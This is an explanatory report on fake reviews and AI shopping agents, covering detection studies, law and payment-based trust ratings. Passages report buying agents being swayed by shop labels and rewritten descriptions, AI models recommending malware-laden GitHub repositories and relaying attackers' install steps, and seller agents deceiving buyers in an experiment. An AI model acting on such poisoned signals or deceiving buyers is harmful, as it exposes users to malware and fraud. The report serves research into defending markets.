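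The agents were less consistent when products differed only slightly. When eight products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 29% of the time. So a seller who honestly earns a slightly higher rating can't rely on these agents to choose its product.

### Where agents resist manipulation

Some sales tactics did not work on the agents. A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. Low-stock warnings such as "Only 3 remaining" had no clear effect on two models and made the third less likely to choose the product. But the shop's own endorsement, an "Overall Pick" label, raised the chance from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a shop bases such labels partly on ratings,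 fake reviews would also influence the agents through the labels.

It is less clear whether agents share people's suspicion of very high ratings. The researchers used a statistical model in which each extra tenth of a star has the same effect on a product's appeal, so they could not have detected an agent's distrust of a 4.9 rating. The agents also saw only average ratings and review counts. An agent that could look up what else each reviewer had praised would have evidence that few people take the time to collect. The next section describes how well such evidence exposes cheats.

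Instructions may also help. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the shop's endorsement. The researchers didn't try telling the agents to distrust ratings. If that warning worked on agents as it did on the shoppers in the British experiment, a developer could give it to every copy at once. The developer would have to test it again after each update, since one new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

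A seller can also influence an agent by rewriting a product's description, without changing its ratings. The researchers gave a second AI model a product's description and its rivals' sales and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing any features. In three quarters of the tests, this made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the gains were often large: an office lamp's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 16.3 percentage points. An honest seller could use this method to make up for a rival's false reviews, though a dishonest seller could combine it with false reviews.

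Sellers' agents may also answer questions and negotiate. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates such a market, with AI agents on both sides that search, ask questions, bargain and pay. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a market experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales. AI agents deceived buyers about products, but there was less deception when sellers staked something on their claims, a safeguard that, unlike ratings, doesn't rely on earlier customers being real.

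### Recommendations for malware

The most serious case so far involves software. Programmers publish code on the website GitHub in project folders called repositories. Users can give a repository a star, which is similar to a "like" on social media, or make their own copy of it, called a fork. Programmers often treat many stars and forks, along with a long history of changes, as signs that a project is safe to use.

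In October 2026 the security company Island reported on 88 repositories whose operators had faked all three, and *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises the findings. The repositories contained working software, but installing it also installed a program that let attackers control the user's computer remotely. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT, without logging in, for the best options for connecting software to Shopify, an online shop service, one of the malicious repositories was among the top recommendations. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer above its search results, also suggested it.

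Island couldn't tell which signal had led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI systems. ChatGPT might have recommended the repository because its description fit the question, in which case it would have done so without the fake stars. To find out whether faked popularity made a difference, someone would have to ask ChatGPT the same question about matched repositories with and without it.

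Island had already described a larger campaign in *AgentBaiting* (2026), published in July. Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. Those add-ons appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues of AI tools, where a developer or an agent might take a listing as a sign of quality. According to Techzine, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all suggested malicious repositories in controlled tests, and sometimes passed on the attackers' installation instructions. A person who gets such a recommendation can still stop before installing anything, but an agent with permission to install software may go straight to running the code.

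## Detecting and punishing fake reviews

Platforms look for fake reviews by examining their wording, the behaviour of the accounts that post them, and the links between reviewers and products. Language models have made wording much weaker evidence. Behaviour and links still help identify fake reviewers, but both also make honest newcomers look suspicious.

### Wording

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and paid 400 people a dollar each to invent another 400, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for them. Three students judged 160 of the reviews and got between 53% and 62% right, where guessing would have got 50%. Software that had learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs were more common in the invented reviews got nearly 90% right.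 The invented reviews read more like fiction, and their writers seemed to have trouble with spatial detail, as one might expect of people who had never seen the rooms.

The method did much worse on reviews from a real site. Yelp publishes the reviews that its filter sets aside as suspicious, and Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, used these as examples of fakes. The word-counting software classified 88.8% of the hotel reviews correctly when they reran it, but at most 68.5% of the Yelp reviews. The paid amateurs had used noticeably different words from real guests, while the people who wrote Yelp's suspicious reviews sounded much like everyone else. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that these people had tried to sound like customers.

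A language model can now write convincing fake reviews for anyone. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write reviews of home and kitchen products in a casual tone, with typing errors and hints of past use. They mixed 25 of these with 25 real Amazon reviews and showed them to 288 adults in Britain, who classified 50.8% correctly. Participants called 36% of the AI reviews fake, but also 34% of the real ones, so their suspicions barely helped them tell the two apart.

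Seven AI models did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. On average they recognised 9% of the fakes, and Grok-3 called every review real. People distrusted glowing praise, so fake complaints fooled them more easily, while the models tended to believe long reviews. Fifty reviews are a small sample, and these were general-purpose models from early 2025 with no training for the task.

Practice may help people recognise AI-written text, though the evidence is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, but also a study in which people who used language models daily for writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, familiarity with language models made no difference, perhaps because short reviews contain few clues.

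Vendors of commercial detectors claim far better results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendor claims that include 99.98% accuracy for Pangram and a 0.08% false positive rate for GPTZero. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives some independent support for the low false positive rates. It ran both detectors on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and the detectors labelled very few of them as AI-written.

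Reviews are much shorter than essays, however. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews averaging 33 words, or roughly 180 characters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared detectors by text length, but its shortest group began at 500 characters. Low error rates on essays and web pages are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors work on two-sentence reviews.

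An attacker can also change the text until it passes. *TH-GNN* (2026) reports that the statistical traces detectors rely on vanish if the attacker paraphrases the text or adjusts the model's word-selection settings. It also reports that such detectors do no better than chance on reviews without text. If a site accepts star ratings alone, Dana's invented customers can post them without writing anything.

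Some newer detectors use a language model as a judge. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026), a small classifier first estimates the probability that a review is fake. If the estimate falls between 0.3 and 0.7, the system passes the review to a language model, along with the most similar reviews from a labelled collection. The system instructs the model to treat formulaic or promotional phrases as signs of a fake and details grounded in experience as signs of a real review. That rule is weak because a fake review can include invented memories of using the product, which Meng and colleagues requested in their prompt.

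### Honest customers who use AI

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not reliably identify fake reviews. Someone who bought a lamp might dictate a few remarks and ask a chatbot to tidy them up, and the detector would flag that honest review. It would also pass a fake review that a hired stranger typed by hand in exchange for a refund.

A platform could try to separate text that AI has polished from text that AI has invented, but this is much harder than detecting AI text. In the study of admissions essays, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted text labeled "mixed" (partly human, partly AI) as AI use. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when they counted its "mixed" label.

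Researchers have made more progress with academic peer reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) has a separate category for human reviews that AI has refined. *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) compares the claims in a review with those AI models make when asked to review the same paper. If a review makes mostly the same points as the models, the judgement in it probably came from a model too. On 5,430 reviews, the detector reached an average F1 score of 70.5%, and 82.4% after training against another model that tried to fool it. The F1 score combines recall, the share of the target reviews that a detector finds, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

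The same idea might work on product reviews, since an invented lamp review can only repeat or embellish the product page. But honest customers also write that a lamp is bright and easy to assemble, and in 33 words they may say nothing else. Until detectors can tell the two apart, a platform that removes reviews for sounding like AI will also remove some reviews by real buyers, quite possibly including those who need help writing in a second language.

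### Behaviour

Behavioural detectors use an account's age, its number of reviews per day, how far its ratings differ from other people's, and its devices and internet addresses. They can also use a product's review history, for example a long gap followed by twenty reviews in two days. On the Yelp data, Mukherjee and colleagues correctly classified 86% of reviews using behaviour, compared with about 68% using the reviews' wording.

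These signals help catch careless cheats. The British consumer group Which? found a business on Trustpilot with 4.9 stars from 974 reviews, even though Trustpilot had already attached a warning about misleading behaviour. First-time reviewers had left 91% of the business's five-star ratings.

But many honest people also write only one review. When Ott and colleagues collected genuine hotel reviews, they discarded those by first-time authors as more likely to be fake. This removed 1,607 of the 3,731 five-star reviews that met their other conditions, or 43%. A site that hid all reviews by first-time authors would lose much of its honest praise. Honest newcomers would be at a disadvantage until they had built a reputation, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

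Organised groups also know what platforms look for. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these groups coordinate in private chats that the marketplace can't see, and review the same product at different times to avoid a burst of reviews. They may also attach a high star rating to negative text. Staggering reviews used to take discipline from dozens of people, but one AI agent can give each of its identities a different routine.

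Devices and internet addresses are harder to fake than the text of a review. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses to detect fake reviews. For each suspicious review, the system retrieves the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days and looks up the users, devices, internet addresses and products connected with them. It then collects other reviews that share those connections. A language model examines this evidence and explains its reasoning so that staff can check it. The system deals with high-risk reviews automatically and passes medium-risk ones to people.

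Lu and colleagues assembled 300,000 reviews and tested the system on part of them. It had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 90.1%, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for JD.com's previous system. Removing the users, devices, addresses and products from its evidence reduced its performance more than removing the similar reviews. So on a site that can see which accounts share a phone, connections between accounts are more useful for detecting fake reviews than similarities between texts. Outside researchers, and buying agents reading the product page, can see only the texts.

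### Links between reviewers and products

Sellers who buy reviews draw on a limited pool of reviewers, who also work for other sellers. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) used this overlap to find those sellers. They took the 1,500 or so products they had found in the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products, and linked any two that the same person had reviewed. Products without bought reviews had few reviewers in common, because Amazon has millions of customers, but products with bought reviews formed dense clusters.

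He and colleagues then trained software on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using one kind of evidence at a time.

| Evidence | Cheating products caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Timing, ratings and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Links through shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

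Detection based on review text produced the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the cheating sellers. Detection based on links between products that share reviewers caught the most, and He and colleagues argue that these links are also the hardest evidence for a seller to fake. A seller can ask reviewers to vary their wording and wait a week before posting, but can't easily find reviewers whom no other cheating seller has used.

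A seller with AI agents no longer has to share reviewers with other sellers. Dana can create eight customers, use each of them once, and leave no link to any other seller. But a behavioural detector may notice that all eight are first-time reviewers. Giving each one a history of five $10 purchases from other sellers costs her $50 per identity. If the site still bans half of them, she needs 16 identities to get eight surviving reviews, which requires $800 worth of purchases, though she may recover some of that by reselling the goods. A review service could spread the cost by using the same identities for many sellers, but those sellers would then have reviewers in common and form a cluster again. Evidence from shared reviewers and evidence from reviewer behaviour are therefore much stronger together than apart, mainly because a seller has to spend money to avoid both, and AI can't reduce that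 expense.

Fake reviews are harder to detect on new products. Zhang and colleagues explain that a newly launched product and its first few reviewers form a small star-shaped network, with no connections to examine beyond those between the product and each reviewer. Fake reviewers can dominate the early ratings before a pattern exists. Zhang and colleagues' detector tries to correct for this by tracking how the network changes over time, and they report accuracies of 89.8% on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from the Chinese site Xiaohongshu.

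### How many honest reviews a detector removes

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which fakes made up a large share of the sample, often half. Fakes may be far rarer on a real site. Suppose 5% of a marketplace's 10,000 reviews are fake, which makes 500 fakes and 9,500 honest reviews. Suppose also that its detector has the same error rates as the word-counting method had on the hotel reviews, where it caught about 90% of the fakes and flagged about 12% of the honest reviews.

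Out of 10,000 reviews, the detector removes 450 of the 500 fakes and 1,140 (12%) of the 9,500 honest reviews. So 72% of the reviews it removes are honest, even though it judges 88% of all reviews correctly. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from other studies, and its last row uses 10,000 products instead of reviews.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Honest items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
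|---|---|---|---|
| People reading AI-written reviews (Meng and colleagues) | 180 | 3,230 | 95% |
| Word counting on Yelp restaurants (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 395 | 4,180 | 91% |
| Word counting on invented hotel reviews (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 450 | 1,140 | 72% |
| All evidence on Amazon products (He and colleagues) | 415 | 1,140 | 73% |

The people in the top row did no better than someone removing reviews at random, who would also be wrong 95% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the word-counting method on a realistic mix of Yelp reviews, about 14% of them suspicious. Its F1 score was about 32%, compared with about 70% when they used equal numbers of suspicious and non-suspicious reviews.

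A platform can reduce the damage by acting only on strong evidence. If it wants 19 out of 20 removals to be correct while catching 90% of the fakes, its detector can flag at most about one honest review in 400. In practice, a stricter threshold also lets more fakes through.

Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before capable language models existed, so every flag was an error. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of honest reviews, both will wrongly flag only 0.25%, or about 24 of 9,500. But two detectors of AI text still can't tell an honest customer who used a chatbot from a fake one.

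JD.com uses another remedy, which is to check reviews only after unusual figures appear or a member of staff asks for a check. Fakes are therefore more common among the reviews its system checks. If 400 out of 1,000 such reviews are fake, the detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 12% of honest reviews removes 360 fakes and 72 honest reviews, so only one removal in six is wrong.

### Nobody has a complete list of fakes

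Training and testing a detector both require reviews correctly labelled as fake or honest. Ott and colleagues knew which reviews were fake because they had commissioned them, but the amateurs they paid a dollar wrote differently from the people behind Yelp's suspicious reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues used the decisions of Yelp's filter as labels, so their 86% result measures how well reviewers' behaviour predicts those decisions, not how many fakes Yelp missed. They concluded that Yelp was probably using behaviour itself.

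This problem gets worse when a platform trains new software on its old decisions. Suppose a site has 1,000 fake reviews and its filter has caught 600. The other 400 are labelled as honest in the training data, so the new software learns to leave similar reviews alone. If a better detector found all 1,000, a test using the same labels would count 400 of its catches as errors. Lu and colleagues don't say how they labelled their 300,000 reviews, so it isn't clear how far this affects their results.

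He and colleagues avoided the problem by watching sellers recruit reviewers. Their labels are the best of any study here, but they cover only sellers who advertised in Facebook groups. Some of the supposedly honest competitors may also have bought reviews elsewhere, which would make the true rate of false alarms lower than the rate in the table. They also looked for clusters among 65,000 products without any labels, and found about 70% of the likely cheats in two groups that contained 3.4% of the products. This is only weak confirmation, because their own software had identified those likely cheats, partly from the same links.

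### What removal figures count

Trustpilot, which hosts reviews of businesses, removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025 (Trustpilot, 2026). In 2024 it removed 4.5 million, 90% of them automatically (TechInformed). Users posted 61 million reviews that year, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, so removals equaled about 7% of the total. The company says more than one in ten reviews in 2025 were fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

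These figures count all the reviews removed, including any honest ones the software removed by mistake, and a rise can mean better detection or more fake reviews. Suppose all 7.8 million were fake and Trustpilot received 10 million fakes in 2025, so that it missed 2.2 million. If it also received 10 million in 2024, it missed 5.5 million that year and has improved greatly. If it instead caught the same 78% in both years, it missed only 1.3 million in 2024, and buyers now see more fakes than before. The published totals are consistent with both cases.

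Comparing the results of two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many fakes both missed. If one finds 400 fakes, the other finds 300, and 240 appear on both lists, then the second found 60% of what the first found. If it also found 60% of all fakes, there are 300 / 0.6 = 500 in total, and 40 are on neither list. This assumes that a fake's chance of escaping one detector doesn't depend on whether it escaped the other. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that AI texts that are easy for one detector to catch tend to be easy for the other, so the method underestimates how many fakes both missed. Planting fakes and counting how many survive is more reliable, as was done with false accounts in the NATO-linked experiment.

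Lerman and colleagues looked for traces of AI among the reviews that Trustpilot had left up in 2023 and 2024. They compared the seven days before OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices with the seven days after. Their control group was the reviews that Trustpilot marks as verified, meaning that it has linked them to a confirmed experience with the business. Compared with verified reviews of the same companies, the average rating in unverified ones fell by 0.017 stars after such an event. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star reviews fell by nearly half a point. The effect came from new models, not price cuts.

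Lerman and colleagues think firms were probably using AI to attack their rivals. They add that Trustpilot's filter may be better at removing false praise, leaving false complaints more visible. Another, innocent explanation is that a better chatbot makes it easier for a genuinely angry customer to write a complaint. The effect is small, and the method measures only the change around each event, so it can't show how many AI-written reviews the site contains. The researchers also found no significant change in how similar the reviews were, so a filter for repetitive text would have found nothing new.

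Removals can also be wrong. Under EU law, users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision about three quarters of the time. Most of these disputes concern social media, and people are more likely to appeal bad decisions, so the figure isn't an error rate for review filters. The centre now also takes disputes about reviews on Google Maps.

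### The law

In the United States, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been in force since October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The rule bans six practices:

- writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
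- publishing reviews by company insiders without saying so
- running a supposedly independent review site about one's own products
- suppressing negative reviews
- trading in fake followers and similar signs of popularity

It applies to businesses that knew or should have known what they were doing, not to sites that merely host other people's reviews.

British law puts more of the burden on the sites. Since April 2025, it has banned businesses from writing or commissioning fake reviews, and anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines without going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under its new powers and imposed over £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. Those totals cover every kind of consumer case, so they don't measure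 action against fake reviews.

The EU has banned fake reviews since 2022, and traders that display reviews must explain whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers. National authorities enforce these rules. In March 2026, Italy's competition regulator fined Trustpilot $4.6 million after finding that it had misled customers about its service and had not checked whether reviews were genuine.

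Some recent American cases have combined charges about reviews with other charges. In November 2026, the online fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay customers $100 million to settle FTC claims that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken delivery promises and misled people about its supply chain, according to Newsroom America. Newsroom America also reported that a federal court had halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation a month earlier. The FTC accuses the company of using deceptive reviews and defrauding people who were being blackmailed over sexual images.

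In September 2026, Singapore's competition authority named a man who had allegedly provided fake reviews to about 100 businesses, using AI-written text, reviewers hired on Telegram, and a dashboard where customers could manage their ratings (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026). A single supplier of that size is a better target than a hundred separate shops. Suppliers aren't always hard to find. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that operate openly, often on Facebook.

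### Whom a fine can reach

If Dana's marketplace catches her eight invented customers, she faces a maximum American penalty of about $425,000. The extra sales bring her at most $54 a month, or $648 a year. A one-in-650 chance of paying the full penalty would cancel a year's gain, though a court would be unlikely to impose the full amount on such a small seller. In the cost formula, even a slight risk of a fine can outweigh the price of phone codes and AI-written text if the authorities can find her and collect the money.

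An investigator can find out who gained from false praise without knowing who ran the false accounts. Dana's name is on the listing, and the marketplace holds her payments. Using an AI agent shouldn't excuse her, either. The CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to any other product, in a statement on Meta's personal agent Muse, which launched in Britain in November 2026. But a regulator may have no practical way of collecting from a seller abroad who has no property in the country and uses a new company name each season. SHEIN could not avoid the FTC so easily, because it has a large American business to protect.

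The marketplace is left to punish small foreign sellers, which it can do without a court order by withholding payments, removing the listing or pushing it down the search results. Whether regulators can make it do so depends on the country. British law requires sites to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, while the American rule exempts sites that only host reviews.

Sherry He and colleagues warn that if Amazon banned every seller with fake praise, sellers would have a reason to sabotage competitors by buying fake praise for them. They recommend lowering a suspected product's position in the search results instead, which takes away the profit from fake reviews and does less harm to a seller who turns out to be innocent. When the fake reviews are negative, there may be no obvious suspect. If someone posts two one-star reviews of a lamp, every competing lamp seller gains a little, and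 the reviews don't show which of them paid.

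## Ratings computed from payments and trust links

Detection and fines deal with false praise after someone has posted it. Some researchers have instead tried to design ratings that invented customers can't change, however many there are. Such a rating differs from buyer to buyer, because it measures how much trust can reach a seller from people the buyer has already dealt with.

Suppose Priya is thinking of buying from Dana, a stranger. Priya has done $50 of business with Omar, and Omar once bought a $30 lamp from Dana. Each relationship is like a pipe whose capacity is the value of past deals. The maximum flow from Priya to Dana, meaning the most that can pass between them through the network, is $30, because the pipe between Omar and Dana can't carry more. If Dana invents eight customers who each pretend to have spent $1,000 with her, the flow from Priya stays at $30, because none of the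 eight has dealt with Priya or Omar.

The general rule comes from a theorem that the maximum flow between two points in a network equals the capacity of the smallest cut, where a cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the points. Dana can add any number of identities and links on her own side of the cut without increasing its capacity. To increase it, she has to deal with someone on the other side.

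### Why the rating has to be personal

Most marketplace scores are symmetric, meaning they depend only on the pattern of dealings and reports and would stay the same if everyone swapped names. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. An attacker could use false identities to build a copy of the whole network, with a counterpart for every real participant. Each counterpart would have the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric score would have to rate them equally, and the attacker would own an identity that ties with the best seller in the market.

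This argument doesn't apply to a personal score, because that score starts from a particular person's account. If it starts from Priya's account, the attacker can copy that account too, but the real Priya's links don't lead into the copied network. The argument also doesn't apply to a score that starts from a fixed set of trusted accounts, though someone has to choose those accounts.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's definition of Sybil-proofness, because no false identity can score higher than the attacker who created it, but that the false identities' scores can still add up without limit. If Dana uses fake sales to link a hundred new seller names to her own, the maximum flow from Priya to each one is $30, and Priya might then trust each with a $30 order. To prevent this,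 a system has to reduce the available capacity as people rely on it.

### Friendship networks

Early defences of this kind used friendships instead of purchases. In SybilGuard, published in 2006, each member of a network sends a message along a long random route from friend to friend, and the people on the route record the sender's digital key. A member accepts a newcomer if the newcomer's route crosses their own and the person at the crossing has the newcomer's key on record. Honest members' routes nearly always cross because their friendships are dense. Most false identities fail because they are friends mainly with each other, so their routes seldom reach honest members.

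The number of false identities accepted depends on the number of friendships between attackers and honest members, known as attack edges. According to Mohaisen and Kim, the maximum accepted per attack edge grows with √n × log n for SybilGuard, where n is the number of members, and with log n for its successor, SybilLimit. Ignoring constant factors, a network of a million members would accept about 14,000 false identities per attack edge under SybilGuard and 14 under SybilLimit. SumUp applies the idea to voting by giving each friendship a limited capacity, so the attack edges limit how many of an attacker's votes are counted. SybilRank lets trust spread for a few steps from accounts that staff know to be genuine, then ranks accounts by how much trust they receive relative to their number of friends.

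All of these methods rely on attack edges being rare, which is doubtful on sites where people accept friend requests from strangers. If one member in a hundred accepts any request, an attacker who sends 10,000 requests gets 100 attack edges, enough to admit about 1,400 false identities under SybilLimit. Some later models therefore assume that a share of honest members will link to anyone. AI agents make the problem worse because they can hold a friendly conversation before sending each request.

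The methods also assume that honest members form one well-connected group. Mohaisen and Kim cite measurements showing that many real social networks are less well connected than this, and a comparison that found the defences sensitive to how people cluster into communities. A close-knit village or language group with few outside friendships can therefore look much like a cluster of fake identities.

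### Bazaar: links made of past sales

Completing a purchase with an honest stranger is harder than befriending one. Bazaar, which Post and colleagues designed for sites like eBay, therefore links accounts that have traded and weights each link by the total value of their successful deals. Before a sale, the marketplace checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller through these links is at least the price. If it isn't, the marketplace can block the sale, require escrow or investigate further.

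Bazaar also closes the gap that Stannat and colleagues describe. If Priya orders a $30 lamp from Dana, Bazaar takes $30 of capacity off the links between them until Priya reports back, so Dana's other seller names can't use it. If Priya is satisfied, Bazaar restores the capacity and adds a direct $30 link between her and Dana. If she complains, Bazaar permanently removes the capacity. A neutral report, or no report before a deadline, restores the capacity without adding a link.

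Bazaar addresses two frauds that Post and colleagues found in eBay's records. One seller built up a good record and then, before the first complaints appeared, took payment for many goods and never delivered them. Another cheated on two expensive sales among hundreds of cheap honest ones and made more from those two than from all the rest. eBay counted a complaint about either expensive sale the same as a complaint about a cheap item, whereas Bazaar deducts the full price.

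False complaints also become harder to make. Dana's rival can't use a new account to damage her links, because a new account has no capacity to order her lamps. The rival would have to trade honestly first, and every false complaint would also use up the rival's own links.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of British eBay data covering 8.9 million purchases in five product categories. They built the network from 80% of the data and simulated sales with the rest. Bazaar wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of the sales that ended in praise, with the lowest rate for clothes and the highest for electronics. The test included only users with at least five transactions, so it left out many newcomers, whom Bazaar is most likely to flag.

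Bazaar would have flagged an estimated £165,000 worth of the sales that ended in complaints, or 36% of their total value. The estimate adds up, across sellers, the amount by which the value of sales with complaints exceeded the value of sales with praise. It assumes that all the praise came early enough to offset the complaints, and some of the complaints may have been about lost parcels rather than fraud.

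### Payments between one's own wallets

Bazaar requires feedback from buyers and a marketplace with a record of every sale. AI agents that pay through x402 leave a public record of payments on a blockchain, usually without feedback. Counting each payment as a vote for the seller would be unreliable because sellers can pay themselves.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They classified 21.2% as fictitious, because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of wallets linked by signs such as a common funder. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify.

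In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. The operator's net cost was under $7,000.

Self-payment is cheap partly because an intermediary called a facilitator submits each x402 payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator started charging per payment on 1 January 2026, though some large operators were winding down at about the same time.

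Payments within a group of linked wallets aren't necessarily deceptive. A company that holds money for thousands of customers' agents might fund all their wallets from one account, and its internal transfers would look similar to deceptive ones. A buyer would still be wrong to count those payments as thousands of independent endorsements.

### Anduin's three ratings

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose a rating that gives no credit for payments inside an attacker's own group. They did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most x402 payments. Their data cover 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

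The network links buyers to service providers and weights each link by how much the buyer has paid the provider in the past 90 days. To rate a provider that is unfamiliar to a buyer, Anduin looks for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the first buyer already uses.

Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a known provider, P, and is considering an unfamiliar provider, Q. One other customer has paid $8 to each of P and Q, and another has paid $1 to each. The three ratings use the same links differently:

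- **Maximum flow** gives Q a rating of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's $4 link to P.
- **Summed flow** lets each customer use the buyer's $4 link separately. The first contributes $4, the smaller of 4 and 8, and the second contributes $1, which makes 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies the buyer's link by the number of customers who have paid both P and Q. This makes $8 of capacity, which the customers share. The first customer's links can carry all of it, so the rating is 8.

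Ramji and colleagues added the two looser ratings because maximum flow gives too many providers the same rating. Many providers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending, and 78% of the buyers in the test had ties among their candidates.

An attacker has to spend money to raise its rating. Suppose the attacker runs Q and no honest buyer has ever paid Q. Every route to Q then goes through a false customer that the attacker controls and that has paid one of the buyer's known providers. Let m be the total that the false customers have paid those providers. The links between the known providers and the false customers form a cut with capacity m, so neither the maximum flow nor the amplified flow can exceed m. The summed rating can't exceed m either, because each false customer contributes at most what it has paid the known providers. To get a rating of 100, the attacker therefore has to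 pay at least $100 to businesses it doesn't control.

More identities can still help the attacker reach that limit. In the example, if one false customer pays P $8, Q's rating is only 4, because the buyer's own link is $4. If two false customers pay P $4 each, Q's rating is 8 under the summed and amplified versions. Only maximum flow keeps the rating at 4 however the attacker divides the money.

### The price of first place

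Ramji and colleagues tested how well each rating predicted which new provider a buyer would choose next, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach the top of every buyer's list. They compared their ratings with raw usage and with ordinary collaborative filtering, which counts how many customers of the buyer's known providers have also paid the candidate provider.

| Rating | Buyer's actual next choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
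|---|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicts almost as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to attack. A false customer can fool collaborative filtering with a tiny payment to a provider the buyer already knows and another to the attacker's provider. Maximum flow has the strictest ceiling but is cheaper to attack than amplified flow, probably because it also gives honest providers lower ratings, which are easier for the attacker to beat.

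The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, but the protection is uneven. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending. An attacker also doesn't need first place if an agent compares the top few results. The model treats each payment to an honest provider as a total loss, although the payment buys a service that the attacker may be able to use or resell.

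The cost figures also depend on who pays the network fees. In the version that Ramji and colleagues used to measure costs, each payment adds its value plus a 1.7-cent fee to a link's weight. If a facilitator covers the fee, an attacker who pays a tenth of a cent gets 1.8 cents of weight. Weighting links by the payments alone avoids this problem, and amplified flow still ranks the right provider first 22.5% of the time. The same objection applies to ranking by raw usage, where the high cost of reaching first place comes from 12.8 million fees.

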